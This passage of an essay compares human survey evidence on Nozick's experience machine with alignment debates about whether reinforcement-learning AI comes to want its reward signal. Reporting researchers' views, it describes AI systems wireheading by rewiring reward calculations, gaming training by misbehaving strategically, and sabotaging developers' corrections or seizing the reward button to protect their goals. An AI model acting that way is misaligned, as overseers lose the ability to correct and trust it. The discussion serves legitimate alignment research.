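The best-known thought experiment on this question is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience the user wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user floats in a tank and believes the experiences are real. Every two years, the user comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their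 lives feel from the inside.

Nozick suggested that people want to do things, not just feel that they are doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And many want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which would bring about in the world whatever the user would have achieved, and found even that disturbing because it would live people's lives for them. None of these explanations makes pleasure the main goal, so the premise about human goals does not depend on which of them is right.

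A later version, from 1989, made the choice permanent and added an optional random device so that life inside could still surprise people. Nozick also asked what parents would wish for their children. Few parents would want their child to have a happy life in which friends only pretended to admire the child's work and a partner was secretly unfaithful, even if the child never found out.

Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. That view concerns what is good for people, while the premise concerns what they want. Someone might think life in the machine would be better for them and still refuse it, perhaps out of duty to a parent. It therefore matters a good deal whether survey respondents are asked which life would be better for them or which they would choose.

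### What people choose in surveys

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. When Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 description to 79 first-year students, 66 preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version, which 71% of participants refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter or leaned that way, and 13% said they would or leaned towards it.

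Later surveys changed the choice. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed it by asking undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would unplug from an experience machine. He had them imagine a visitor who apologised and explained that their brains had been plugged into the machine by mistake, and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

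Weijers asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine. He now had to choose one permanently, and would not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and society, assume that the machine always worked, and say what was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself".

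In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) returned to the participant's own life and offered a one-person machine that would be vastly more enjoyable than reality and include enhanced versions of the user's favourite people. In a second version, the participant's real family and friends had all gone into their own machines, so staying in reality meant losing contact with them.

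| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for oneself | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, machine more enjoyable | 77 students | 55% |
| For Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 online workers | 10% |
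| One-person machine, for oneself | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

The answers range from 10% to 87%, so no single figure shows how many people would give up reality for pleasure. Some groups were also very small. With 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In the two questions about Boris, participants judged what would be best for him, which is less direct evidence of what they want for themselves.

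### How much status quo bias explains

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that many people who would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine would also choose to stay if they were already in it. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most of those asked to imagine they are already inside should want to leave. Only 54% of De Brigard's first group did, and 59% of another group chose to stay when told that life outside was nothing like the life they had known. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that risk aversion may also play a part.

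The encyclopedia article makes the effect of the status quo look larger than it is by contrasting the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's study, where choosing reality meant going to prison. An earlier round of Weijers's surveys offers a better comparison. Of 124 students, 60% recommended the machine for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% of 93 others who advised a stranger without that history. Removing the status quo therefore changed the answers by about 12 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Most of the gap between 16% for Nozick's machine and 55% for Boris must have other causes, such as clearer wording and the ease of choosing for somebody else.

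Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. Basil Smith argued that people who leave a familiar life lose particular things they value, above all the people they know. Consistent with this, Weijers later found that acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when participants would lose their family and friends whether or not they plugged in. Many of those who refuse the machine seem to do so because they don't want to lose the people they know.

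Status quo bias is a serious difficulty for Nozick's argument, because it would mean that refusals don't show that people value reality. It does less damage to the premise about human goals, because a student who turns down a lifetime of bliss out of attachment to the present life has still turned down the bliss. In the Monaco version, half the students kept their existing lives when they could have been rich artists, which would be surprising if their overriding aim were pleasure.

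Refusals that a pure pleasure-seeker could also have made are a bigger problem. In Weijers's test of Nozick's machine, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, for example that the machine might break down. Someone who cares only about pleasure would also avoid a faulty machine. Counting all of these people as would-be users reduces the refusals from 66 of the 79 students to about 44, which is still a majority but a much smaller one. Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality also ignored the terms, compared with 39% of the other participants who chose it. Dread of the electrodes may explain more of the refusals. Nozick told readers to disregard it, but people put off going to the dentist even when they know that going would spare them pain.

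Rowland's survey avoids much of this by comparing two equally happy lives, so someone who wanted only pleasure would have no reason to prefer the real one. Of the 81 participants, 73 still preferred the real life for Boris. The encyclopedia article objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers, and that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting they saw no difference. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another doubt about such comparisons, because people may prefer the real life for moral reasons, since it does some good for others. That would matter for a theory of well-being, but people who want to do good for others still want something other than pleasure.

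Rowland's result shows that most people care about something besides pleasure, but not how much they care about it. Someone who cared a hundred times more about pleasure than about reality would also choose reality when the pleasure was equal.

### Pleasure without the pizza

Smaller choices may be easier to judge than a lifetime in a tank. Turner imagines a person about to eat pizza who can have either the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. People who simply wanted to have eaten pizza would take the pizza.

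If pleasure were the reward signal, most people would therefore count as reward optimizers by Turner's own definition, at least when it comes to pizza. Turner does not think pleasure is the reward signal, and he treats the pizza choice as a sign that people are usually weakly motivated by pleasure. Pizza is also an easy case, since apart from the calories there is little reason to eat it except the taste. Many people would presumably choose to spend an evening with a grieving friend, even if it brought them no pleasure, over having the pleasant feeling of comforting someone without helping anyone.

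In an online discussion with Byrnes, a commenter suggested that a mathematician would refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having solved a famous problem. Byrnes answered that it depends on what the drug provides. He thinks relieving curiosity and feeling admired are primary rewards, but solving a problem is not. He expects a mathematician to refuse a false memory of the solution, or a bare good feeling like the one cocaine gives. But the mathematician might well accept a pill that led to solving another important problem and being admired by people who mattered. Some would even accept being given the solution in secret and take the credit for it.

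These are guesses about an imaginary person, but they show that choices can reveal goals other than the thing itself or the feeling it brings. A mathematician who happily swapped one problem for another did not want the first problem above all else, but one who also turned down the feeling when it came alone did not want only the feeling. The mathematician may have wanted something between the problem and the signal in the brain, such as understanding or admiration.

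Hindriks and Douven tested something similar with an "experience pill", which makes people feel much better but leaves them in the world with their perception of it intact. Acceptance was 53%, compared with 29% for their version of the machine. Mousa (2024), in *'Experience machines'*, reports that 89% would take another pill, which improved their abilities rather than their feelings. So about half the participants would accept pleasure that their circumstances did not warrant, provided they could keep their actual lives. More wanted to function better, though greater ability can also lead to pleasure.

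### Psychological hedonism and Butler's objection

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Friends, food and knowledge are then means to pleasure, however sincerely a person claims to value them. One argument for this view is that wants often fade when the enjoyment does. Someone who has loved jazz for years may stop listening to it during a depression, when it no longer brings enjoyment. The music hasn't changed, so it looks as if the listener wanted the enjoyment. And if people learn to want things because those things have brought pleasure, it seems natural to conclude that pleasure was the goal all along. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein used a similar argument to explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. He held that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in contact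 with reality.

Hedonists can also point out that a thought may be rewarding before anything happens in the world. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that natural selection is too slow to set people's goals from day to day, so their goals must rest on patterns of reward. That reward can arise entirely in the imagination. The owner of a painting may enjoy believing that Matisse painted it, and that enjoyment can sustain the belief whether or not it is true. On this account, a person might turn down the experience machine because, at the moment of choosing, the thought of a real life is more pleasant than the thought of life in a tank.

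The weak point in these arguments is that they infer what someone wants from what caused the want. Pleasure may have caused someone to love jazz, and a pleasant thought may cause them to choose to stay in reality, but neither fact shows that they are aiming at pleasure. To reconcile their theory with the surveys, hedonists have to suppose that people who knowingly choose the less pleasant life are unconsciously pursuing pleasure. Unless that unconscious desire can be detected independently, no choice could count as evidence against the theory.

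The English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked this view more directly in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that eating gives us pleasure because we have an appetite for food. Without that appetite, eating would please us no more than swallowing a stone. The pleasure depends on an earlier desire for food, so that desire cannot itself be a desire for the pleasure. Likewise, a mother enjoys good news about her son because she already wants him to do well. Nozick similarly observed that people want certain experiences only because they first want to do the things themselves.

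Butler's argument works well for pleasures that consist in getting what one wanted, such as a mother's pleasure at good news. It works less well for simple sensations, since a newborn baby enjoys a sweet taste without first wanting sugar. And once a person has found that eating is pleasant, they can eat for the pleasure, even if an appetite had to come first. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson also objected in *Unto Others* (1998) that people may desire food before they feel the pleasure of eating and still want the food only as a means to that pleasure. Hedonists never denied that people desire food, only that they desire it for its own sake.

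### Results that nobody lives to see

People sometimes act for results they will never experience, which might seem to refute hedonism. For example, a dying woman pays a lawyer to draw up a will so that her children can keep the house. She will feel nothing when they inherit it. She also can't have learned to make wills by being rewarded when one of her own took effect, because a will takes effect only after the person who made it dies.

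Hedonists reply that she makes the will for peace of mind, which she enjoys while she is still alive. Making a will usually brings both peace of mind and a house for the children, just as eating brings both pleasure and food, so the fact that she makes one can't refute them. Again, a choice that separates the two would test the claim. Suppose she could either take a free pill that gave her a false memory of signing a will, or sign a real one, forget having signed it, and spend her last weeks worrying about it. If she wanted only peace of mind, she would take the pill. Most parents would surely sign the will, though no one appears to have surveyed them.

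The hedonist could say that she would avoid the pill to spare herself a few moments of guilt, but that guilt would have to outweigh weeks of worry. It is also hard to see why she would feel guilty about leaving her children without a home unless she already cared what became of them. Butler's argument is strongest here, because her pleasure in providing for them makes little sense without that earlier concern.

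### Morillo and Schroeder on the reward event

Carolyn Morillo argued in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990) that what people ultimately want is an event in the brain's reward system. She drew on experiments in which animals worked to stimulate particular places in their own brains. In her view, food, friendship and mathematics all motivate us because they set off this event. Which things set it off is an accident of how our brains developed, and a creature with different wiring could find the same satisfaction in something we would think worthless. If Morillo is right, the third premise is false, because people want very nearly what the selection argument predicts a learner will want.

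Timothy Schroeder used much of the same science to reach the opposite conclusion in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He held that desiring something for its own sake is having a brain that treats it as a reward, which means that representing the thing as happening tends to produce the signal that drives reward learning. A father wants his daughter to be safe if the thought that she is safe tends to produce this signal in his brain. The signal makes his state a desire, but the desire is for her safety, just as a signature makes a contract to sell a house binding, but the contract is about the house.

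The two theories disagree about whether a false belief can give someone what he ultimately wants. Suppose the father hears that his daughter has landed safely when her plane is missing, and his reward system responds just as it would to true news. Morillo's theory implies that he has got what he ultimately wanted, at least until he learns the truth. On Schroeder's theory he has not, because his daughter is not safe. When the father finds out, he will think he was wrong to believe he had what he wanted, which favours Schroeder's theory.

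Morillo's defenders could answer that the father's horror is itself part of how the reward system works, and that he is a poor judge of his own motives. That is possible, and stimulation experiments do show that the event can make an animal work for more of it. But they fall far short of showing that every other want is secretly a want for the event. Schroeder's theory explains why the reward system matters so much to desire without claiming that everyone is mistaken about what they care about.

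Schroeder's theory builds the answer into the definition of desire, so someone who defines desire differently need not accept that the father wants his daughter to be safe for her own sake. It also needs a rule for which signals count, since some dopamine neurons respond to surprise or to habitual movements without any reward. Even so, it describes how a reward signal could determine everything a creature wants without being one of the things it wants. The argument from the human case depends on this being possible, and people's choices suggest that it often happens.

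### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. A creature with the weak drive wants a higher reward signal, other things being equal, while a creature with the strong drive would do anything to get one. Byrnes roughly equates the drive in humans with the desire to feel good, and thinks almost everyone has the weak form and almost nobody has the strong one.

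The surveys and thought experiments support this, as long as the drive is for pleasure. The evidence for a weak drive is that 53% would take the experience pill, that 42% would enter Weijers's one-person machine, and Turner's pizza choice, if he is right about it. If the drive were strong, nearly everyone would have accepted Nozick's machine, except those who doubted it would work.

Ruling out a strong drive is not enough to establish the third premise, because the two degrees are far apart. Suppose a woman values keeping her real life at 30 units. She would refuse a machine that gave her 20 extra units of pleasure and accept one that gave her 40. She has no strong drive in either case, since she would not give up her real life for a small enough gain in pleasure. But if most people's lives outside pleasure were worth very little to them, pleasure would still be their main goal.

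Rowland thinks many people care about both pleasure and contact with reality, but care more about pleasure. He points to De Brigard's students, who were much readier to stay in the machine when reality was a prison than when it was a fortune in Monaco. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prisoner loses freedom and company as well as pleasure. The balance probably also depends on how a person's life is going. In Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to choose the machine, as were people with a keen interest in virtual reality. Weijers tested many possible influences without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance.

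The evidence therefore suggests that most people have a weak drive towards pleasure and few have a strong one. This makes the premise plausible for most people, but a sizeable minority may value pleasure more than any other single thing.

Refusing a pleasure machine is also different from refusing dopamine. None of the surveys offered people a change in their dopamine, and someone can turn down a life of simulated friendships without having any opinion about dopamine. Nozick's machine provides whole lives full of novels, mountains and love affairs, and a dopamine signal alone would leave out nearly everything that makes the machine tempting. Since dopamine may produce wanting without much pleasure, even someone who cared only about pleasure could have good reason to decline it. A person who wanted dopamine bursts might get few of them from a machine that supplied steady, predictable bliss,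 and would need to switch on Nozick's random device.

Everyone who answered these surveys was also judging a reward they had never felt. Weijers told participants to imagine that they had already tried the machine and remembered how enjoyable it was, but imagining a trial does not reinforce anything the way a real trial would. People who have had electrodes in their brains or have used cocaine have some firsthand knowledge of this kind of reward, which the students lacked.

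## How a learner can come to want things other than its reward signal

People learn from reward all their lives, yet most of them want other things more than pleasure, let alone dopamine. AI systems may or may not share the cause, so knowing it would help predict whether they will turn out the same way. Turner, Byrnes and Ngo have proposed several explanations. Some concern which thoughts reward strengthens, and others how a learner that already has goals chooses between plans. All of them depend on conditions that can fail to hold, in people as well as in machines.

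### Credit goes to active thoughts

On the pizza evening, the diner is thinking about friends, the route and the menu, so reward strengthens those thoughts. It rarely strengthens a thought about reward, because the diner rarely has one. Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, the brain gives credit to whatever thought is active at the time. Nobody chooses which thought gets the credit, and it can go to the wrong one. He retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, then discovered later that evening that she was coming down with the flu.

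A training algorithm called REINFORCE shows the same dependence in a machine. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published it in 1992, and several methods for training language models are close relatives of it. After each action, it changes the network by this rule:

change = α × (reward − baseline) × direction

Here α is again the learning rate, and the baseline is usually an average of past rewards. The direction is the adjustment to the network that would make the action it just took more likely in the same situation. Reward therefore determines how much the network changes and whether the change makes the action more or less likely. The action and the calculations that produced it determine what changes inside the network.

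Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for each piece of rubbish it bins and would get 1,000 for pressing its own reward button. If it never presses the button, the 1,000 never enters the training formula, however long training lasts. One alignment forum commenter compared this to a computer program that can take one of two branches. The training calculation includes how the branch that ran affected the result, but not what the other branch would have done.

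Turner uses this point against a mathematical argument that learners will seek reward. Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learners will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. But if those theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The proofs only hold if the learner works out the value of every option or tries them all, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

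Thoughts about enjoyment are not rare, however, and they can get credit in more situations than specific thoughts can. "This will feel good" can get credit when someone eats a pizza, goes to a concert or takes a swim, but the thought of seeing friends can get credit only on evenings with friends. Turner accepts that a wide range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could strengthen reward-based thinking in this way. But he points out that a diner thinking about reward also thinks about the shop and the food, so those thoughts get some of the credit too.

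Credit assignment can also turn a means into an end. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out without knowing why, because the act itself had become attractive. In the same way, a learner that at first thought about reward only as a way of getting something else could come to want reward for its own sake.

Turner's original essay also argued that a system early in training would have no reason to think about reward. If a robot puts rubbish away in a blue room, it is no more likely to think "this will lead to reward" than "this will lead to the wall being blue". Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement begins. In a later post under the name TurnTrout, he says it still seems to apply to people, who value their friends, happiness and interests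 long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Happiness fits this argument less well than friends do, because a child can think about feeling happy without knowing any neuroscience, and that thought is closer to the reward signal than a thought about friends is.

### Cues come before the signal

Byrnes suggests that timing also makes the reward signal less likely to become the goal. If credit goes mainly to whatever slightly precedes a prediction error, the signal itself arrives too late to get much of it. Cues such as the smell at a shop door or a friend's text message come early enough to get credit.

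The brain seems to manage this timing carefully. Byrnes imagines being punched in the back while thinking about a television programme. His attention has to move to the punch before his brain assigns the blame, or he would come to expect back pain whenever he thought about the programme. The delay also differs between kinds of learning. Nausea makes people and animals dislike what they tasted a few hours earlier rather than a few seconds earlier, which is useful because bad food takes hours to cause illness. Cells in the brain's taste area apparently stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, which marks them for credit if nausea follows.

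Timing makes the signal a poor candidate for credit, but a learner can still come to want an action that reliably produces the signal, because the action comes before it. If a rat presses a lever and stimulation reaches its brain half a second later, the lever is a strong candidate for credit. The rat may then want to press the lever rather than to have the signal, but its behaviour will look the same either way until somebody connects the electrode to a different lever.

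### Earlier goals block later ones

A child learns early that eating candy brings rewards, and learns years later that those rewards come with certain signals in the brain. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explains why the later discovery does not make people crave the signals. Candy already predicts the rewards, so there is almost no prediction error left to make the new idea attractive. He calls this "finders keepers", because the first thing that predicts a reward well usually keeps the credit for it.

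Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Steinberg and colleagues relied on it in their test of dopamine. Leon Kamin reported it in the late 1960s, in rats that had learned to press a bar for food. Sixteen times, he played a noise that ended in an electric shock, and the rats learned to stop pressing when they heard it. He then added a light to the noise for eight trials, which still ended in a shock. When the light later came on alone, the rats pressed the bar at nearly their normal rate. Rats that had received only the eight trials with light and noise together almost stopped pressing when they saw the light alone. On Kamin's scale, where 0.5 means that a cue has no effect and 0 means that the animal stops pressing completely, the two groups scored about 0.45 and 0.05.

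Kamin concluded that animals learn about a new cue only when the outcome surprises them. In support of this, rats did learn to fear the light if he made the shock stronger when he introduced it. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed the idea as a rule:

ΔV(cue) = k × (λ − V(total))

ΔV(cue) is the change in the value of one cue, and λ is the reward that arrives. V(total) is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The learning rate k is between 0 and 1 and depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the kind of reward. All the cues present share one error, so a cue can gain value only from reward that the others don't already predict.

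In this example, the candy has a reward of 10 and k is 0.2 for both ideas. By adulthood, the idea of candy has a value of 9.8. The person then learns about the brain signal and from then on thinks of both the candy and the signal whenever there is candy. The first error is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2, so each idea gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their total value is now 9.88, so the next error is 0.12 and each idea gains 0.024. The gains keep shrinking, and the value of the idea of the signal never exceeds 0.1.

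| What the person learns | Final value of "candy" | Final value of "signal in my brain" |
|---|---|---|
| Candy first, signal later | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Both from the start | 5 | 5 |
| Signal first, candy later | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Candy first, but candy sometimes fails and the signal never does | 0 | 10 |

Blocking makes a learner more likely to want whichever thing it learned about first. Children learn about candy before they learn about neuroscience, so blocking favors wanting candy over wanting dopamine. If a learner had the idea of reward before it discovered its task, blocking would favor wanting the reward signal.

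The last row is the most serious problem for the argument. One piece of candy in five is stale and brings no reward, and the person somehow thinks of the signal only when eating the other four. Candy alone would settle at a value of 8, the average reward. Each good piece now produces a positive error, which raises the value of both ideas, and each stale piece produces a negative error, which lowers only the value of candy. After a few hundred pieces, the rule has moved all the value to the idea of the signal. Blocking therefore delays the better predictor but does not stop it, as we would expect from Christiano's version of the selection argument. The person is safe mainly because nobody can tell, before biting, which pieces will set off the signal, and a thought about the signal that comes up with every piece, good or stale, predicts nothing that candy does not.

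Blocking also fails if something creates the prediction error directly, as the stimulation did in Steinberg's rats. By the same reasoning, a person with an electrode could learn to want the switch no matter how accurately candy predicted its own reward.

Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rats and mice in which they failed to find it. Jonathon Crystal, a contributor to *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, calls blocking a core finding about how animals learn and cites these failures as a sign that the replication crisis has reached even research on basic learning mechanisms. Fabian Soto objected to the concepts and methods of Maes and colleagues, but they maintained that their failures were meaningful. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, sides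 with Soto, citing how noticeable and how separate the cues were, the use of several test trials, and the reliance on a single comparison procedure.

Blocking does appear in people, though sometimes only weakly. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* describes a task in which 200 participants learned which foods caused an allergic reaction. Their average allergy rating was 0.55 for foods that blocking should have affected and 0.61 for other foods. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.15 standard deviations. We may learn little about how desires form from a task about allergies, but the small effect is a reason to doubt the near-total protection in the candy example. Blocking probably happens under some conditions, and an explanation of human goals that depended on it alone would be fragile.

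### Whether the learner can observe its reward

Ngo thinks reward is a hard goal for an AI system to learn because the system usually doesn't observe it while acting. The system uses text, video or other data to decide what to do during a task, and the reward usually goes to the training process afterwards. Similarly, people can see candy but not dopamine. Ngo compares this to how people learn to care about their children more easily than about their genes.

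Byrnes adds that the brain may be built to credit some causes for an outcome more readily than others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they do not easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with vomiting. If parts of the brain that predict reward receive only sights, sounds and tastes, they cannot give credit to an abstract idea about neurons. Byrnes offers this tentatively and says he is still confused about how it works.

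Christiano disagreed, replying that an AI system only ever observes its training data and that reward seems to be another kind of data with an equally central role. Some training methods include a component that only predicts reward, so reward is hardly remote to such a system. He also rejected the comparison with genes, because our ancestors did not know what genes were, while an AI system will understand reward during its training. He suggested comparing a wish to have children with a wish to leave a legacy after death, which many people have even though they will never observe their legacy.

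Christiano is right that understanding matters, because a person can want a distant or invisible thing once they have an idea of it. Byrnes agrees that people can only like what they have a concept of. The legacy example shows that people can learn such a goal, but it doesn't show that they learn it as easily as a visible one. Christiano found Ngo's objections more convincing on another point, that a set of narrow habits may earn nearly as much reward as a policy that aims at reward.

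They also disagreed about what a desire for reward would mean outside training. Ngo imagined an agent that knows its developers will use its work for training only if it misbehaves badly. If it wants to earn reward, it seems to have a reason to misbehave just enough to get into the training data. Christiano answered that training would remove this habit, because the misbehaviour would score badly whenever it was used for training. He expects training to produce an agent that acts as though it is being trained and ignores its own influence on whether it is. Such an agent is coherent, but its goal is much more complicated than "get reward", which lends some support to Ngo's point about difficulty.

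Ngo's explanation accounts well for people's indifference to the wiring of their reward centres. But it gives no reason to expect them to prefer friends to pleasure, because they can feel pleasure, and at about the right time.

### Plans judged by present values

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels almost nothing either way when he imagines taking it. He explains this by separating what a person knows about a plan from how attractive the plan is. People can learn about cocaine from books, but he notes that they get addicted after using it, not after reading about it. The attraction comes mostly from values that the brain adjusts after direct experience, and reading about how cocaine binds to dopamine transporters hardly changes those values.

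As a rough illustration, suppose cocaine would bring 50 units of reward and dinner brings 10. A planner that compared forecasts of reward would choose cocaine, but a person who compares current values, with dinner at 10 and untried cocaine at 0, chooses dinner. Under the temporal-difference formula with a learning rate of 0.2, one dose raises the value of cocaine to 10 and a second raises it to 18. The person now prefers cocaine to dinner, even if neither the drug nor their knowledge of it has changed.

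Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) contrasts two kinds of agent. It argues that highly intelligent reinforcement learners would aim to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, later explained the contrast with a box that calculates how good an outcome is. A reinforcement learner of the kind Dewey describes predicts what the box will output and chooses the plan with the highest predicted output. The other kind, an observation-utility agent, uses the current box to judge each possible future.

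Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot has a box that outputs 1 for each piece of rubbish in the bin. The robot could bin ten pieces, or it could rewire the box to output 1,000. Both kinds of agent know exactly what rewiring would do. The agent that predicts outputs scores the plans at 10 and 1,000, so it rewires the box. The observation-utility agent uses the present box to evaluate each imagined future. That box counts ten pieces of rubbish in the first and none in the second, so the agent scores the plans at 10 and 0 and starts collecting rubbish.

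Byrnes thinks people are closer to the second agent, except that experience keeps adjusting the box. A person judges a plan by their current values, and afterwards a simple process moves those values towards the reward that actually came. Such a learner's brain works by reinforcement throughout, but the learner does not plan to get reward. This protection is limited, because if the adjustments continued until the person's values matched the reward perfectly in every situation, the person would value wireheading as highly as the reward signal scores it. Byrnes calls this a catch-22 for AI developers, who need the system's values to move some way towards the reward, or it will learn nothing useful, but do not want them to move all the way.

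The cocaine example is limited because people often act on hearsay. They order a dish because a friend praised it, and everyone who has taken cocaine first took it without having felt its effects. Byrnes's account can accommodate this if what they hear describes something they already value, such as excitement or belonging to a group. But most people also value feeling good in general. Someone who does, and who believes that an electrode would make them feel very good, has everything needed to form a plan to get one. Whether they form that plan depends on how carefully they think and what else they value.

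### Protecting present goals

Turner's robot left its reward button alone because pressing it could have weakened its interest in rubbish. An agent with almost any goal has the same reason to avoid changing its goals, since it would probably do less for its current ones afterwards.

People protect some of their wants more than others. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and would not mind if that preference reversed, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who regards pizza as Byrnes regards ice cream has no reason to refuse an electrode just to preserve their taste for pizza, but a parent who expects the electrode to weaken their love for their children has a strong reason to refuse it.

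The protection requires the agent to foresee how its goals would change and to judge that future by its present goals. An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have then could score very well by adopting goals that anything satisfies. Turner accepts that an AI might press the button by accident early in training, and that credit assignment would then make it more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee the effect, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

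An agent can also protect its goals in ways its developers don't want. Byrnes expects that an AI with strong desires will by default try to sabotage whatever process edits them, including its developers' corrections. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to produce the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button just to stop anyone from changing its values, which could look very much like wanting reward to an observer. An agent that is still learning what to value can have a similar problem. For instance, a household robot that currently values tidiness might avoid asking its owner whether tidiness matters. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when an agent's present values bias which new values it learns, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the bias.

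For people, goal protection is probably the most convincing of these explanations once they know what an electrode or a drug can do, but it does not explain where their goals came from. It also explains little if a person has few other strong wants, or expects the signal to leave those wants intact. For example, a parent would not expect one evening of artificial pleasure with no after-effects to weaken their love for their children.

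### A strong enough algorithm may find the signal

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accepts much of Turner's account but draws a less reassuring conclusion. A real AI system's sensors, reward calculation and training software are part of the world it acts in. Its possible policies include doing the task, changing the reward calculation, overwriting the memory that holds the result, and making a single transistor misfire. Policies that bypass the calculation can reach the highest reward. Gao therefore expects a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm to select policies that wirehead, whatever those policies can be said to want.

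Gao doubts that a policy can want "reward" itself, because nothing in the physical system is uniquely the reward. A policy might instead want a certain place in memory to hold a large number, which is a fact about the world just as rubbish being in a bin is. So in his view, a wireheading system and a useful one both pursue things in the world. Training may produce either one, depending on how strong the algorithm is, how easily a policy can wirehead, and which kinds of policy the algorithm tends to find first.

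Gao explains the human case in the same terms, with the reward system as the learning algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. People identify with the policy, which can predict that an electrode would produce a great deal of reward. The reward system is much simpler and has no information about electrodes until one is in place. It then starts to change the rest of the brain so that the person wants to keep the electrode. On this view, people avoid wireheading because their planning is sophisticated enough to keep the most dangerous rewards away from their simpler reward system, and they become addicted when that planning fails to foresee the result.

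A critic in the comments objected that even a powerful algorithm learns only from what the current policy does, so if a clever policy avoids the button, the algorithm gets no evidence about it and cannot reinforce pressing it. Gao replied that this assumes a weak algorithm, which makes slight changes to the current policy after observing what it does. A stronger one might contain its own model of the world and choose which policies to try. He also imagined a human reward system that could plan a little and subtly steered its owner towards addictive things before the rest of the brain had recognised the addiction.

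Both people are right about the algorithm they have in mind. REINFORCE cannot use the 1,000 points for pressing the button until the robot presses it, but once it does, by chance or by mistake, the reward in the formula is a hundred times the usual one. Gao's argument mainly adds a different reading of the human evidence. If people are safe because their reward systems are simple, their safety is poor evidence about a learner that has a much more capable training process or explores far more widely.

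### Agents that plan with a model of the world

Turner's essay mainly concerns model-free learning, in which reward adjusts a policy directly and the algorithm does not require the policy to plan. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that this focus is too narrow, because people and modern AI systems also plan. A model-free algorithm can also produce a policy that plans, so limiting the argument to model-free learning does not permanently avoid this objection.

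Gwern's example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, involves a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose the left lever. When the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the other lever, the network keeps choosing left because it has learned only a fixed habit. The experimenter then trains a network that has a memory and receives its own past rewards as input, and moves the reward back and forth many times during training. If the reward moves again after training ends, this network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the correct one. If an extra input showed which lever would give the reward, the network would learn to switch without a mistake.

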